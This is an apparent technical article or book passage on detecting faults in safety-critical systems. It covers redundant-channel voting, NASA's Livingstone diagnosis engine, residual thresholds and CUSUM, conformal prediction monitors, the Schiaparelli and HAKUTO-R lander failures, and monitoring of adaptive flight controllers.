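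To test a vision system, the tester might mirror an image and check that a pedestrian detected 40 pixels from the left edge is now detected 40 pixels from the right. The tester has to know which changes are harmless. Mirroring doesn't affect whether a figure is a pedestrian, but it may turn a road sign into something that isn't one.

The method can also catch some cases where a planner misses a valid plan, without anyone having to solve the planning problem by hand. Suppose a planner finds a plan under a power limit of 1,500 watts but none for the same goals under a limit of 2,500 watts. If the limit only caps power use, the first plan would still work under the higher limit, so the planner missed a valid plan.

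Relations between outputs must also allow for legitimate variety. For example, closing a road cannot shorten the shortest route. If a planner returns a 12-kilometre route with the road open and an 11-kilometre route with it closed, it missed the shorter route when the road was open. This is a fault if the planner is supposed to find the shortest route, but not if any safe route under 15 kilometres is acceptable. Consistent mistakes can also satisfy a relation. A vision system that misses a pedestrian in both an image and its mirror image passes a check that the two outputs agree.

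### Channels that disagree without being wrong

Many aircraft run several channels in parallel and compare their outputs during operation. Avižienis contrasts this with recovery blocks, which require engineers to write a specific acceptance check for every service, whereas a voter can look for consensus with one generic rule. Identical copies of a program offer little protection against design errors because they tend to fail together. The channels therefore need different designs, whose outputs rarely agree to the last digit.

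Inexact voting treats two outputs as agreeing if they differ by less than a tolerance. Suppose three healthy channels command elevator angles of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6 degrees and the tolerance is 0.4. The first agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third disagree, so the voter needs another rule for choosing which outputs to use. Middle-value selection avoids this problem by using the middle of the three values. If the third channel fails and commands 25 degrees, the output is 4.3. One faulty channel cannot push the middle value outside the range of the two healthy ones.

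That guarantee is only useful if every value between two good answers is also good. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle by steering 10 degrees left or right. One healthy channel commands left, the other commands right, and a faulty channel commands straight ahead. The middle value is straight ahead, which steers the robot into the obstacle.

Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević examine a disagreement between two channels with different jobs in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. In their design for a self-driving car, a commander plans a trajectory, and a monitor independently calculates the free space, the area in which the car can drive. The monitor passes the trajectory on only if all of it lies inside that space. Because the monitor has to be simpler and safer than the commander, it represents obstacles less precisely.

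A car that needs 2.2 metres of width is approaching a 3.5-metre gap between two parked vans. The commander adds a margin of 0.2 metres to each van, which leaves 3.1 metres, and plans a route through the gap. The monitor adds 0.7 metres to each, which leaves 2.1 metres, and rejects the route. Both channels are working as designed and the route is safe, but the rejection may make the car brake suddenly, which the driver behind may not expect. False alarms of this kind are a practical problem. *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from an earlier blind-spot monitor that reacted quickly but often braked unnecessarily.

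Mehmed and colleagues' remedy is to send the monitor's free space to the commander before it plans. If $F_C$ and $F_M$ are the two free spaces, the commander plans only inside the part they share:

$$F_{\text{merged}} = F_C \cap F_M \subseteq F_M$$

Any trajectory inside the merged space is also inside the monitor's space, so a working monitor will not reject it. The car now goes round the vans or stops before them instead of braking halfway through a manoeuvre, though the ride may be less comfortable. If the monitor overlooks an obstacle, the merged space still excludes every obstacle the commander has seen.

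The team proved that false alarms cannot occur in an abstract model, using a method that checks the first few steps and then shows that every run of good steps is followed by another good step. The proof assumes that at most one channel is faulty at a time and that two working channels always have some trajectory in common. The second assumption usually holds, if only because the car can stop, but it could fail if the monitor's outline of an obstacle suddenly grew when the car was already too close to stop. The team did not address missed detections.

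The team had expected the system to output either the ideal trajectory or none. While they were building the proof, the model checker found a third possibility, in which a faulty commander produces the wrong trajectory but the monitor accepts it because it is safe, which is correct for an acceptance check.

### How Livingstone ranks explanations

The same problem arises in diagnosis, where the plausible answers are causes instead of trajectories. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes NASA's Livingstone, which served as Remote Agent's diagnosis engine. Livingstone uses a model of each component's normal and faulty modes. It tracks the commands sent to the spacecraft, predicts what the sensors should show, and searches for candidate diagnoses, each a combination of faults consistent with the actual readings.

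The ranking uses Bayes' rule. If $\tau$ is a possible change in the components' modes and $O$ is the set of observations, then

$$p(\tau \mid O) \propto p(O \mid \tau)\, p(\tau)$$

The prior $p(\tau)$ reflects how often such a change happens. The factor $p(O \mid \tau)$ is zero if the change contradicts the observations and one if it guarantees them. Williams and Nayak admit that intermediate values are hard to estimate.

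Trying every combination would take too long, so Livingstone starts with the most probable one and uses each contradiction to rule out others. Suppose the first candidate is that nothing has failed. The model predicts thrust, but the accelerometer shows none. The prediction depended on the valve, the engine and the accelerometer all working, so at least one of them is not working. Livingstone can now skip every candidate in which all three work, whatever the state of the rest of the spacecraft.

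Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft, a scaled-down version of the Saturn probe Cassini. It had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about $3 \times 10^{43}$ combinations of modes. In each of seven failure scenarios, Livingstone examined between 4 and 16 candidates and took at most 5.5 seconds on a 1990s workstation. Six scenarios ended with two candidate explanations and the seventh with three, because the spacecraft had too few sensors to tell them apart. Extra sensors add weight, so spacecraft designers accept some ambiguity.

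### A response that works for both causes

Consider a spacecraft with two main engines and an accelerometer that senses their thrust. The computer opens the valve to the left engine, and the accelerometer reads zero. Either the valve is stuck closed or the accelerometer is dead. Suppose these faults are independent, with a 2 in 1,000 chance of a stuck valve and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dead accelerometer.

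| Candidate | Prior probability | Probability given a zero reading |
|---|---|---|
| Only the valve is stuck | 0.001998 | 66.6% |
| Only the accelerometer is dead | 0.000998 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.000002 | 0.07% |

Acting on the most probable candidate would be wrong a third of the time. Livingstone instead looks for the cheapest command that achieves the goal in every state it still considers possible. If $S$ is that set of states, $G$ is the set of states that meet the goal, and $T(s,u)$ is the result of command $u$ in state $s$, the command must satisfy

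$$T(s,u) \in G \quad \text{for every } s \in S$$

| Response | If the valve is stuck | If the accelerometer is dead |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the left engine | No thrust | Normal thrust |
| Start the right engine as well | Normal thrust | Double thrust |
| Shut off the left engine and start the right | Normal thrust | Normal thrust |

Only the third response is acceptable under both causes, and it also works if both faults are present. The computer should use the clock to decide when to end the burn, since the accelerometer may be broken. If the mission needs 3,600 seconds of thrust and the switch happens after 10 seconds, the left engine has contributed either nothing or 10 seconds. Running the right engine for 3,595 seconds gives a total of 3,595 or 3,605 seconds, an error of about 0.14 per cent either way.

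Starting Cassini's second engine was the safe choice, but it meant firing pyrotechnic valves, which can change position only once and need much more power than ordinary valves. If there were time, it would be better to look first for extra evidence that is easy to get, such as a change in fuel pressure.

Engineers can look for such ambiguities before launch. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) explains that a model checker can run two copies of the spacecraft model side by side and search for pairs of histories with different internal states but identical observations. If it finds a pair, the designers can add a sensor or ensure that one response covers both.

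### Wrong answers that pass

Switching engines works for the listed causes, but both engines depend on the same helium supply to push fuel out of the tanks. If a regulator in that supply had failed, the right engine might not fire either. Checking an action against every state Livingstone still considers possible can also miss the true state, because Livingstone keeps only the likely histories. A search over complete histories would grow exponentially with time, according to the slides *Trajectory Representation*. Kurien and Nayak describe a partial solution in *Back to the Future for Consistency-Based Trajectory Tracking*. When new observations rule out all the histories the program has kept, it goes back and revises its earlier assumptions. It does not do this if a wrong history still fits the observations.

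In *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, Lindsey and Pecheur report a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They tested Livingstone on a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental NASA space vehicle. In one test, the computer commanded a helium valve to close, but the simulator made it stick open. Livingstone detected a problem and returned five candidate diagnoses. The first four were faults in the switch that reports the valve's position, and the fifth was an unknown fault in the valve. None was the correct diagnosis, "stuck open". A controller that acted on the top candidate would have treated the valve as closed while helium flowed into the propellant tank. The mistake cannot be due to an inaccurate hardware model, because the simulator and Livingstone used the same model. Lindsey and Pecheur suspected the fault rankings, the limits on the search or a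 bug in Livingstone.

Their own test also needed an acceptance check. They first required some candidate to match the simulated faults exactly, but this produced too many irrelevant errors, since a broken component often does no harm until something uses it. They then required only that at least one candidate contain no faults other than those the simulator had injected. This weaker check exposed the X-34 error and four others in a run of more than 10,000 states. But the candidate "nothing has failed" contains no faults, so it always passes, even when Livingstone has missed a dangerous fault.

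Experience in service also tends to loosen checks. Melliar-Smith recommended logging every rejection so that engineers could later find the ones where the check was at fault. Wrongly accepted outputs don't appear in that log, so engineers who use it to tune a check will see many reasons to loosen the check and few to tighten it.

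## Detecting faults in sensors, actuators and learned components

Livingstone tracked valves that were open, closed or stuck, but most aircraft sensors and actuators produce continuous signals. A fault may shift such a signal by no more than ordinary noise does. To detect the fault, a computer predicts each sensor's reading and checks whether the actual reading differs by too much, or for too long, to be chance.

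### The residual

The difference between a measurement $y$ and the value $\hat{y}$ that a model predicts is called the residual:

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t)$$

Suppose an autopilot commands an elevator to move to 4.0 degrees. The actuator needs time to get there, so the model predicts 3.2 degrees after a tenth of a second. If the position sensor reads 3.1, the residual is −0.1 degrees, which may be noise. If the sensor still reads zero, the residual is −3.2 degrees and something has probably failed.

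Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, sets out the theory for linear systems. The measurements depend on the commands $u$, disturbances $d$ such as gusts, faults $f$ and noise $w$:

$$y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f + G_w w$$

Each $G$ describes how one kind of input affects the measurements over time. If the model predicts $G_u u$, subtracting the prediction leaves

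$$r = G_d d + G_f f + G_w w$$

The commands have cancelled out, so a healthy aircraft can manoeuvre without changing the residual, as long as the model is accurate. Gusts still affect the residual, but designers can often remove their effect by combining sensors. For example, two airspeed sensors register the same gust, so the difference between their readings contains only faults and noise. However, if some disturbance could reproduce a fault's effect on every measurement, no filter of this kind can detect the fault.

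Other faults affect the residual only briefly. A filter that keeps correcting its model from the measurements may adapt to a constant sensor error within seconds, so the residual returns to zero while the error remains. Varga calls a fault strongly detectable only if the residual stays nonzero for as long as the fault persists.

### Eleven false alarms an hour

Noise never cancels completely, so the designer chooses a threshold $\tau$ and has the computer react only when $|r| > \tau$. Suppose the sensor delivers 50 readings a second, the healthy residual follows a Gaussian bell curve, and the threshold is four standard deviations on either side of zero. A healthy reading then crosses the threshold with probability $6.33 \times 10^{-5}$. That sounds small, but an hour contains 180,000 readings:

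$$180{,}000 \times 6.33 \times 10^{-5} \approx 11 \text{ false alarms an hour}$$

A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but hide more of the small faults. Designers often add a persistence test instead, which declares a fault only after several consecutive readings have crossed the threshold. If the readings are independent, requiring three in a row gives

$$180{,}000 \times (6.33 \times 10^{-5})^3 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-8} \text{ false alarms an hour}$$

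or about 5 in 100 million hours.

The persistence test also delays detection. For a large fault, the delay is the 40 milliseconds between the first reading and the third. For a fault that shifts the residual by two standard deviations, only about one reading in 44 crosses the threshold, and the average wait for three in a row is 29 minutes.

### Adding up small deviations

The persistence test is slow with small faults because it ignores every reading below the threshold. A long series of readings that are all slightly high is strong evidence of a fault, even if none of them is remarkable alone. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds this evidence up. According to *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), Page introduced it in 1954, and its running total is

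$$W_n = \max(0, W_{n-1}) + \ln \frac{f_1(r_n)}{f_0(r_n)}$$

where $f_0(r_n)$ is the probability density of the latest residual if the system is healthy, and $f_1(r_n)$ is its density if the system is faulty. Readings that fit the fault better push the total up, and readings that fit the healthy system push it down. Because the total restarts from zero whenever it goes negative, years of healthy operation cannot build up credit that would hide a new fault. The test declares a fault when $W_n$ reaches a threshold.

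For a Gaussian residual with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a fault that shifts it by $2\sigma$, the logarithm simplifies to $2r_n/\sigma - 2$. A healthy reading lowers the total by 2 on average, and a faulty one raises it by 2. With a threshold of 30, detection takes about 15 readings, or 0.3 seconds.

The designer sets the threshold according to how often false alarms are acceptable. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states that a threshold of $\ln \gamma$ keeps the average interval between false alarms at $\gamma$ readings or more. It also cites a proof that no other test with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter average detection delay in the worst case. That result assumes that the designer knows how large the fault will be. In practice, designers tune the test to the smallest fault that matters.

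The following averages assume independent Gaussian readings taken 50 times a second. The CUSUM column uses two totals, one for upward and one for downward shifts, both tuned to a $2\sigma$ shift with a threshold of 30.

| Shift in the residual | One reading beyond $4\sigma$ | Three in a row beyond $4\sigma$ | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 11 an hour | 5 in 100 million hours | At most 3 in 100 million hours |
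| $1\sigma$ | 15 seconds | 94 days | 5 seconds |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.9 seconds | 29 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.13 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| $5\sigma$ | 0.02 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

Declaring a fault after three threshold violations in a row detects large faults nearly as fast as CUSUM and is much easier to explain to a reviewer, but it is useless for small faults.

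Detection time also uses part of the safety margin. In the wall example, a detection time of 0.3 seconds at 20 m/s uses 6 metres, so the monitor must start 46 metres from the wall instead of 40.

### When the noise has a memory

The figure of 5 in 100 million hours comes from multiplying three probabilities, which is valid only if each reading is independent of the one before. Residuals in flight are often not independent, because a gust or a small error in the aerodynamic model can push the residual the same way for half a second, or 25 readings.

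Suppose that after one reading crosses the threshold, the next has an 80 per cent chance of crossing it too. There are still about 11 crossings an hour, but they come in runs that average five readings, with about 2.3 runs an hour. Sixty-four per cent of these runs ($0.8^2$) last at least three readings, so the persistence test produces about 1.5 false alarms an hour, roughly 30 million times the calculated rate. Sampling faster makes the problem worse because neighbouring readings become more alike. CUSUM has the same problem because it adds up the effect of the gust as if each reading were independent.

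Another assumption is that the noise is Gaussian. *New sequential probability ratio test* adapts a relative of CUSUM to residuals that follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. With Laplace noise, the four-sigma threshold gives about 630 false alarms an hour, and three consecutive readings would exceed it about once every 130 hours, even if the readings were independent. On flight data from an Airbus A380 elevator actuator, the adapted test performed noticeably better than the technique then in use on that aircraft.

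Engineers can make the persistence test longer than a typical gust, or measure the false-alarm rate on recorded flights. But recordings cannot confirm a rate of 5 in 100 million hours, because that would take about 65 million hours without a false alarm. Testing cannot demonstrate ultra-high reliability for the same reason.

Another approach uses worst cases instead of probabilities. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a fault in which a spurious signal makes a control surface oscillate 1 to 10 times a second. The oscillation puts extra loads on the airframe. If a computer could reliably stop it within a set number of cycles, designers could leave out some structural reinforcement and save weight. With a limit of three cycles, for example, the computer would have 3 seconds at the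 lowest frequency and 0.3 seconds at the highest.

Their detector calculates the largest error that a healthy actuator could produce, given bounds on sensor noise, aerodynamic load and hydraulic pressure. It declares a fault only when the readings are inconsistent with those bounds. If the bounds are right, false alarms are impossible, whether or not the noise is Gaussian or independent. However, if the bounds are wide, the detector can miss small oscillations. Two hours of fault-free flight data from Airbus supported the theory, but even with no false alarms, a test that short rules out only rates above about 1.5 an hour at 95 per cent confidence. Airbus's A350 already flies with a different, certified detector for this fault.

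### Which part has failed

Isolation means working out which component is at fault. Suppose three airspeed sensors read 80, 80 and 95 m/s. Each pair of sensors gives a residual that does not depend on the third sensor.

| Residual | Value here | If sensor 1 fails | If sensor 2 fails | If sensor 3 fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 2 − sensor 3 | −15 | Zero | Non-zero | Non-zero |
| Sensor 1 − sensor 3 | −15 | Non-zero | Zero | Non-zero |
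| Sensor 1 − sensor 2 | 0 | Non-zero | Non-zero | Zero |

Each column is a fault signature, and the values match the last column, so sensor 3 is probably faulty. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes the same pattern for actuators, using a bank of filters. Each filter ignores one fault and responds to all the others, so when a fault occurs, the only filter that stays below its threshold identifies the failed part.

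Comparing three airspeed sensors in pairs identifies a faulty one only if the other two work. If two sensors fail separately, all three residuals are usually non-zero and don't show which sensor still works. If two sensors ice up and both read 50 m/s, the residuals match those for a fault in the healthy sensor. Varga calls a scheme strongly isolating if it can identify any number of simultaneous faults. This usually requires one residual for each fault and more sensors than designers can fit.

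Fault signatures can also come from a vehicle's physics. In *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Cruz and colleagues simulated rotor failures on a six-rotor drone (hexacopter) in turbulence. They set upper and lower limits on pitch, yaw and roll, and had a program check every 0.1 seconds for the following combinations.

| Failed rotor | Pitch | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|
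| 1 (front) | Below its limit | Below its limit | Not needed |
| 2 (side) | Below its limit | Above its limit | Below its limit |
| 6 (opposite side) | Below its limit | Above its limit | Above its limit |

When a rotor fails, the drone tips because it loses that rotor's lift and turns because it loses that rotor's twisting force. Neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions, so the yaw reading distinguishes a front rotor failure from a side rotor failure. The roll reading then identifies which side rotor failed. The published program treats low pitch with normal yaw as normal, which helps to avoid false alarms when turbulence tips the nose down without turning the drone. It identifies failures of only the front and two side rotors.

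### Inputs unlike the training data

Calculating a residual requires a prediction, and nobody has a formula for what a neural network should detect in a camera image. Monitors for learned components therefore often check whether the input resembles the component's training data. The same question arises for flight controllers that learn during flight and for robot control policies.

A learned component can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Paul and colleagues also describe a stall detector based on vibration sensors in an aircraft wing. Wind-tunnel tests gave the mean and spread of the signal's energy at various airspeeds and wing angles. Suppose the energy averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in normal flight, and 10 with a standard deviation of 2 in a stall. A reading of 40 is far from both and may mean that the sensor has broken. But Bayes' rule gives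 a probability of almost 100 per cent for a stall, because 40 is even less likely in normal flight.

The detector therefore applies two tests. One requires the probability of a stall, or of no stall, to exceed a set level such as 99 per cent. The other requires the reading $x$ to lie close to at least one flight condition in the data:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)} < z$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean for that condition and $\Sigma$ is its covariance, which describes the spread. With a single measurement, the left side is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The reading of 40 is 15 standard deviations from the stall data, so it fails the test with $z = 2$, and the proof of the detector's properties does not cover it.

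Images have too many dimensions for a simple distance measure to work well, so engineers use rougher signs. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, Yuning He and Johann Schumann at NASA studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line in a flight simulator. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error. Developers had trained it only on images from 9 a.m. It worked well around noon, but after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, its success rate fell so far that it effectively stopped working.

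The monitor allows the network to steer only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. It also checks the brightness and sharpness of the image, whether the aircraft is on a part of the runway the training data covered, and whether the network's outputs jump or freeze. The time restriction is easy to verify, but time of day is only a proxy for shadows. The restriction would stop the network even on an overcast afternoon, and it would not detect a parked aircraft's shadow at noon.

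Persistence tests are useful here too. The NASA team tolerates short violations of most rules to avoid too many false alarms. For example, an aircraft already well to the right of the line may point further right for up to 10 seconds. Whether 10 seconds is short enough depends on the aircraft's speed and its distance from the edge.

### Conformal prediction

For many learned monitors, the remaining problem is where to set the threshold. Conformal prediction sets it from past examples and guarantees a limit on the error rate, without assuming a normal distribution.

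Suppose a monitor gives every situation a score, with low scores for dangerous ones. The designer collects $N$ examples that became unsafe, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and chooses a tolerable miss rate $\varepsilon$. The alert threshold is the $k$-th score $s_{(k)}$, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Now a new unsafe case arrives with score $s_{N+1}$. If it is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the $N+1$ cases is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Therefore

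$$P(s_{N+1} \le s_{(k)}) \ge \frac{k}{N+1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

With 50 unsafe examples and a miss rate of 10 per cent, $k$ is 46, and the monitor catches a new unsafe case with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2 per cent. Fifty examples cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, about 2 per cent, unless the monitor always gives an alert. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a thousand takes 999 unsafe examples, and one in a billion takes nearly a billion. Engineers can collect that many only in simulation.

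The guarantee covers missed detections but not false alarms, so a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies only on average across all unsafe cases. If 5 per cent of those cases involve an aircraft with an unusually weak rudder, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet an overall limit of 5 per cent on missed detections.

Exchangeability is the condition most likely to fail. If the simulator never included a damaged wing, the guarantee does not cover an aircraft with one. An adaptive controller can also violate the condition, because it may change how the aircraft behaves after engineers have collected the examples.

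### A warning for test pilots

Test pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only approximately, and they need to know when to abandon a manoeuvre. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, November 2025) describes a monitor for this purpose. The researchers tested it in simulation with a flight model from members of the US Air Force Test Pilot School. In each run, a simulated pilot applied rudder for one second in one direction, then one second in the other. The team drew the aircraft's characteristics at random from a known range. A run became unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the monitor had to warn at least 0.25 seconds before that.

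Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor takes the three latest sets of measurements and uses a linear formula to predict the state $\hat{y}$ a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares this prediction with stored predictions from unsafe runs ($y_u$) and safe runs ($y_s$):

$$s(\hat{y}) = \min_{y_u} \lVert \hat{y} - y_u \rVert^2 - \min_{y_s} \lVert \hat{y} - y_s \rVert^2$$

A low score means the nearest stored example is unsafe. Conformal prediction sets the score at which the monitor gives an alert.

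The team built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 new unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 trajectories. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum, and the monitor left most safe runs undisturbed. Removing the prediction step made the monitor worse. The full monitor outperformed every alternative except a simpler one, which predicted the sideways acceleration and used its closeness to the 0.5 g limit as the score. The more elaborate comparison is therefore worthwhile mainly where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula, for example when it depends on a lengthy structural analysis.

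The results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for the warning system. The test aircraft came from the same simulator as the examples, so exchangeability held by construction, and no pilot had to respond. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light, so a pilot would have almost no time left to recover the aircraft.

### Schiaparelli, 19 October 2016

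A large residual shows that a measurement and a prediction disagree, but either can be wrong. Two landers crashed after their software resolved such a disagreement incorrectly.

*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of the official inquiry into Schiaparelli, which the European Space Agency built to practise landing on Mars. When the parachute opened, the lander swung harder than its designers had expected and rotated faster than its sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it was saturated. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, though it was swinging back and forth. This made the estimated orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

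The project team had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. The Planetary Society's *Schiaparelli investigation update; crash site in color from HiRISE* quotes an early ESA statement that the saturation lasted about a second. An error that grows by 165 degrees in a second would grow by only 2.5 degrees in 15 milliseconds. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

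The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To find the altitude $h$, the software multiplied the radar distance $R$ by the cosine of the estimated tilt $\alpha$:

$$h = R \cos \alpha$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 kilometres would give an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

Schiaparelli's fault detector correctly detected that the radar and the motion sensors disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of disagreement, and had decided that the lander could not land without radar. So after the time limit, the software used the radar data anyway and combined them with a wrong estimate of the lander's orientation.

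The Schiaparelli lander released its parachute because its estimated altitude was below ground. Its thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

No check rejected a negative altitude. The inquiry recommended adding one, along with a check for a drop from 3.7 kilometres to a negative altitude within a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, since its radar would then have pointed at the sky. Even with the altitude rejected, the lander would have needed another way to land. The inquiry believed that the radar could have supplied the missing orientation and that, with suitable backup modes, a safe landing might have been possible.

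### HAKUTO-R, 26 April 2023

The software on HAKUTO-R Mission 1, a lunar lander built by the Japanese company ispace, rejected correct altitude data. ispace (2023) reported that the measured altitude rose sharply when the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder and reports that its reading was correct. The measurement differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its data from then on.

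The designers had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. A basic filter of this kind accepts a measurement only if

$$|y - \hat{y}| \le \tau$$

Suppose the threshold is 1 kilometre, the estimated altitude is 2 kilometres and the true altitude is 5 kilometres. The filter rejects the correct reading of 5, which leaves the estimate uncorrected, so it rejects the next correct reading as well. Waiting to see whether the disagreement persists would not help, because the cliff is real and the disagreement will last. A long series of readings that agree with one another suggests that the estimate is wrong, but an altimeter with a constant error would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between a wrong estimate and a faulty altimeter requires another source of information, such as a second altimeter or a map of the terrain.

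The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. Its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route, so they gave no warning that the edge of a crater could trip the filter.

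## Monitoring flight controllers that learn in flight

An adaptive flight controller treats a large residual as a sign that the aircraft has changed, whereas HAKUTO-R's software treated one as a sign that a sensor had broken. The controller adjusts its own parameters until the residual shrinks, which can keep a damaged aircraft flying. But if a sensor fault caused the residual, the controller adapts to a change that did not happen and removes the residual that a monitor could have used to find the fault.

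### The error equation and the update law

Many of these controllers use model-reference adaptive control. A reference model calculates how the aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the controller adapts to make the aircraft's response match. The model can be very simple. For roll on the X-15 rocket plane, it was a first-order lag with a time constant of a third of a second. If the pilot commanded a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, the model reached 6.3 degrees per second after a third of a second and 9.5 after a full second.

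Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, gives the equations for the type of controller that NASA flew on an F-15. For a single axis, let $e$ be the model's rotation rate minus the aircraft's. A conventional controller corrects in proportion to $e$ and to its accumulated total $z = \int e\,dt$, and uses a stored model of the undamaged aircraft to work out the control deflections. Suppose damage adds an unexpected acceleration $f$. A neural network estimates it, and the controller subtracts the estimate $u_{ad}$ from the acceleration it commands. The error then follows

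$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K_p e - K_i z + u_{ad} - f$$

If the estimate is right, the last two terms cancel and the error dies away as it would on an intact aircraft.

The network's estimate is a weighted sum, $u_{ad} = \sum_i \theta_i \phi_i$, where each $\phi_i$ is a fixed function of the measured motion and control positions, such as the roll rate or the product of two rates. The network learns by changing the weights $\theta_i$. In its simplest form, the update law is the rule given earlier for the Aberdeen jet, $d\theta_i/dt = -\gamma\, e\, \phi_i$. Tiwari's version also uses the accumulated error $z$.

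### Drift, oscillation, slow learning and bad data

Noise can push a weight in the same direction for hours, an effect called parameter drift. Suppose $\phi$ is the measured roll rate and the pilot is flying straight, so the model's roll rate is zero. Then $e = -\phi$, and the update law becomes $d\theta/dt = \gamma\phi^2$, which is never negative. With $\gamma = 1$ and sensor noise of 0.1 degrees per second, the weight climbs by about 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour, on a healthy aircraft. Nguyen notes that a bounded disturbance can make a parameter grow without limit while the control signal stays bounded, so a monitor that checked only the control signal could miss the drift.

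A larger weight means stronger feedback, and strong feedback combined with a delay causes oscillation. If a correction of strength $\theta$ acts on a rotation rate $x$ after a delay $T$, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\theta\, x(t - T)$$

and the motion is stable only while $\theta T < \pi/2$. For a delay of 0.05 seconds the limit is about 31, which the drift above would reach in roughly 50 minutes. A high learning rate $\gamma$ also reduces the delay that the system can tolerate, while a low one makes it slow to respond to damage. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a newer design, L1 adaptive control, that separates the two, so that only the computer hardware limits the speed of adaptation.

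Learning can also be too slow to help, because a system that flies an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful, as Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Another problem arises once the aircraft is flying well. The commands then hardly change, and the algorithm may start fitting its parameters to sensor noise. Engineers can add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very difficult to verify.

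Tiwari found an extreme case in recursive least squares, a common method for learning a model of the damaged aircraft. Suppose the true output is $2x_1 - x_2$, but every sample has $x_2 = 2x_1$, such as (1, 2) or (3, 6). The output is always zero, so an initial estimate of zero for both coefficients fits perfectly and never changes. When Tiwari added random fluctuations of 0.1 per cent to such data, the estimate still had a 10 per cent error after 10,000 updates. A model of an adaptive flight controller that NASA had supplied produced almost exactly this pattern. Multiplying the data by a large constant sped up the learning.

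The last problem is a faulty sensor. If a roll-rate sensor reads 20 per cent low, the aircraft seems sluggish, and the controller strengthens its commands until the reading matches the model. The aircraft then rolls 25 per cent too fast, even though the tracking error $e$ is zero. To catch this, a monitor needs a second source of roll-rate data, or must at least check the weights and the size of $u_{ad}$ as well as $e$.

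### The X-15 and the accident of 1967

The X-15's adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, looked for signs of instability instead of calculating weights from the tracking error. The aircraft flew to altitudes above 100 kilometres, where its tail surfaces had almost no air to push against, so the gain it needed varied enormously during a flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the signal that drove the gain:

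$$y = |G_f\, \delta_{ad}| - k_{set}$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the adaptive controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that keeps only the frequencies at which instability was likely, and $k_{set}$ is a threshold. The gain fell when the oscillation exceeded the threshold and rose otherwise.

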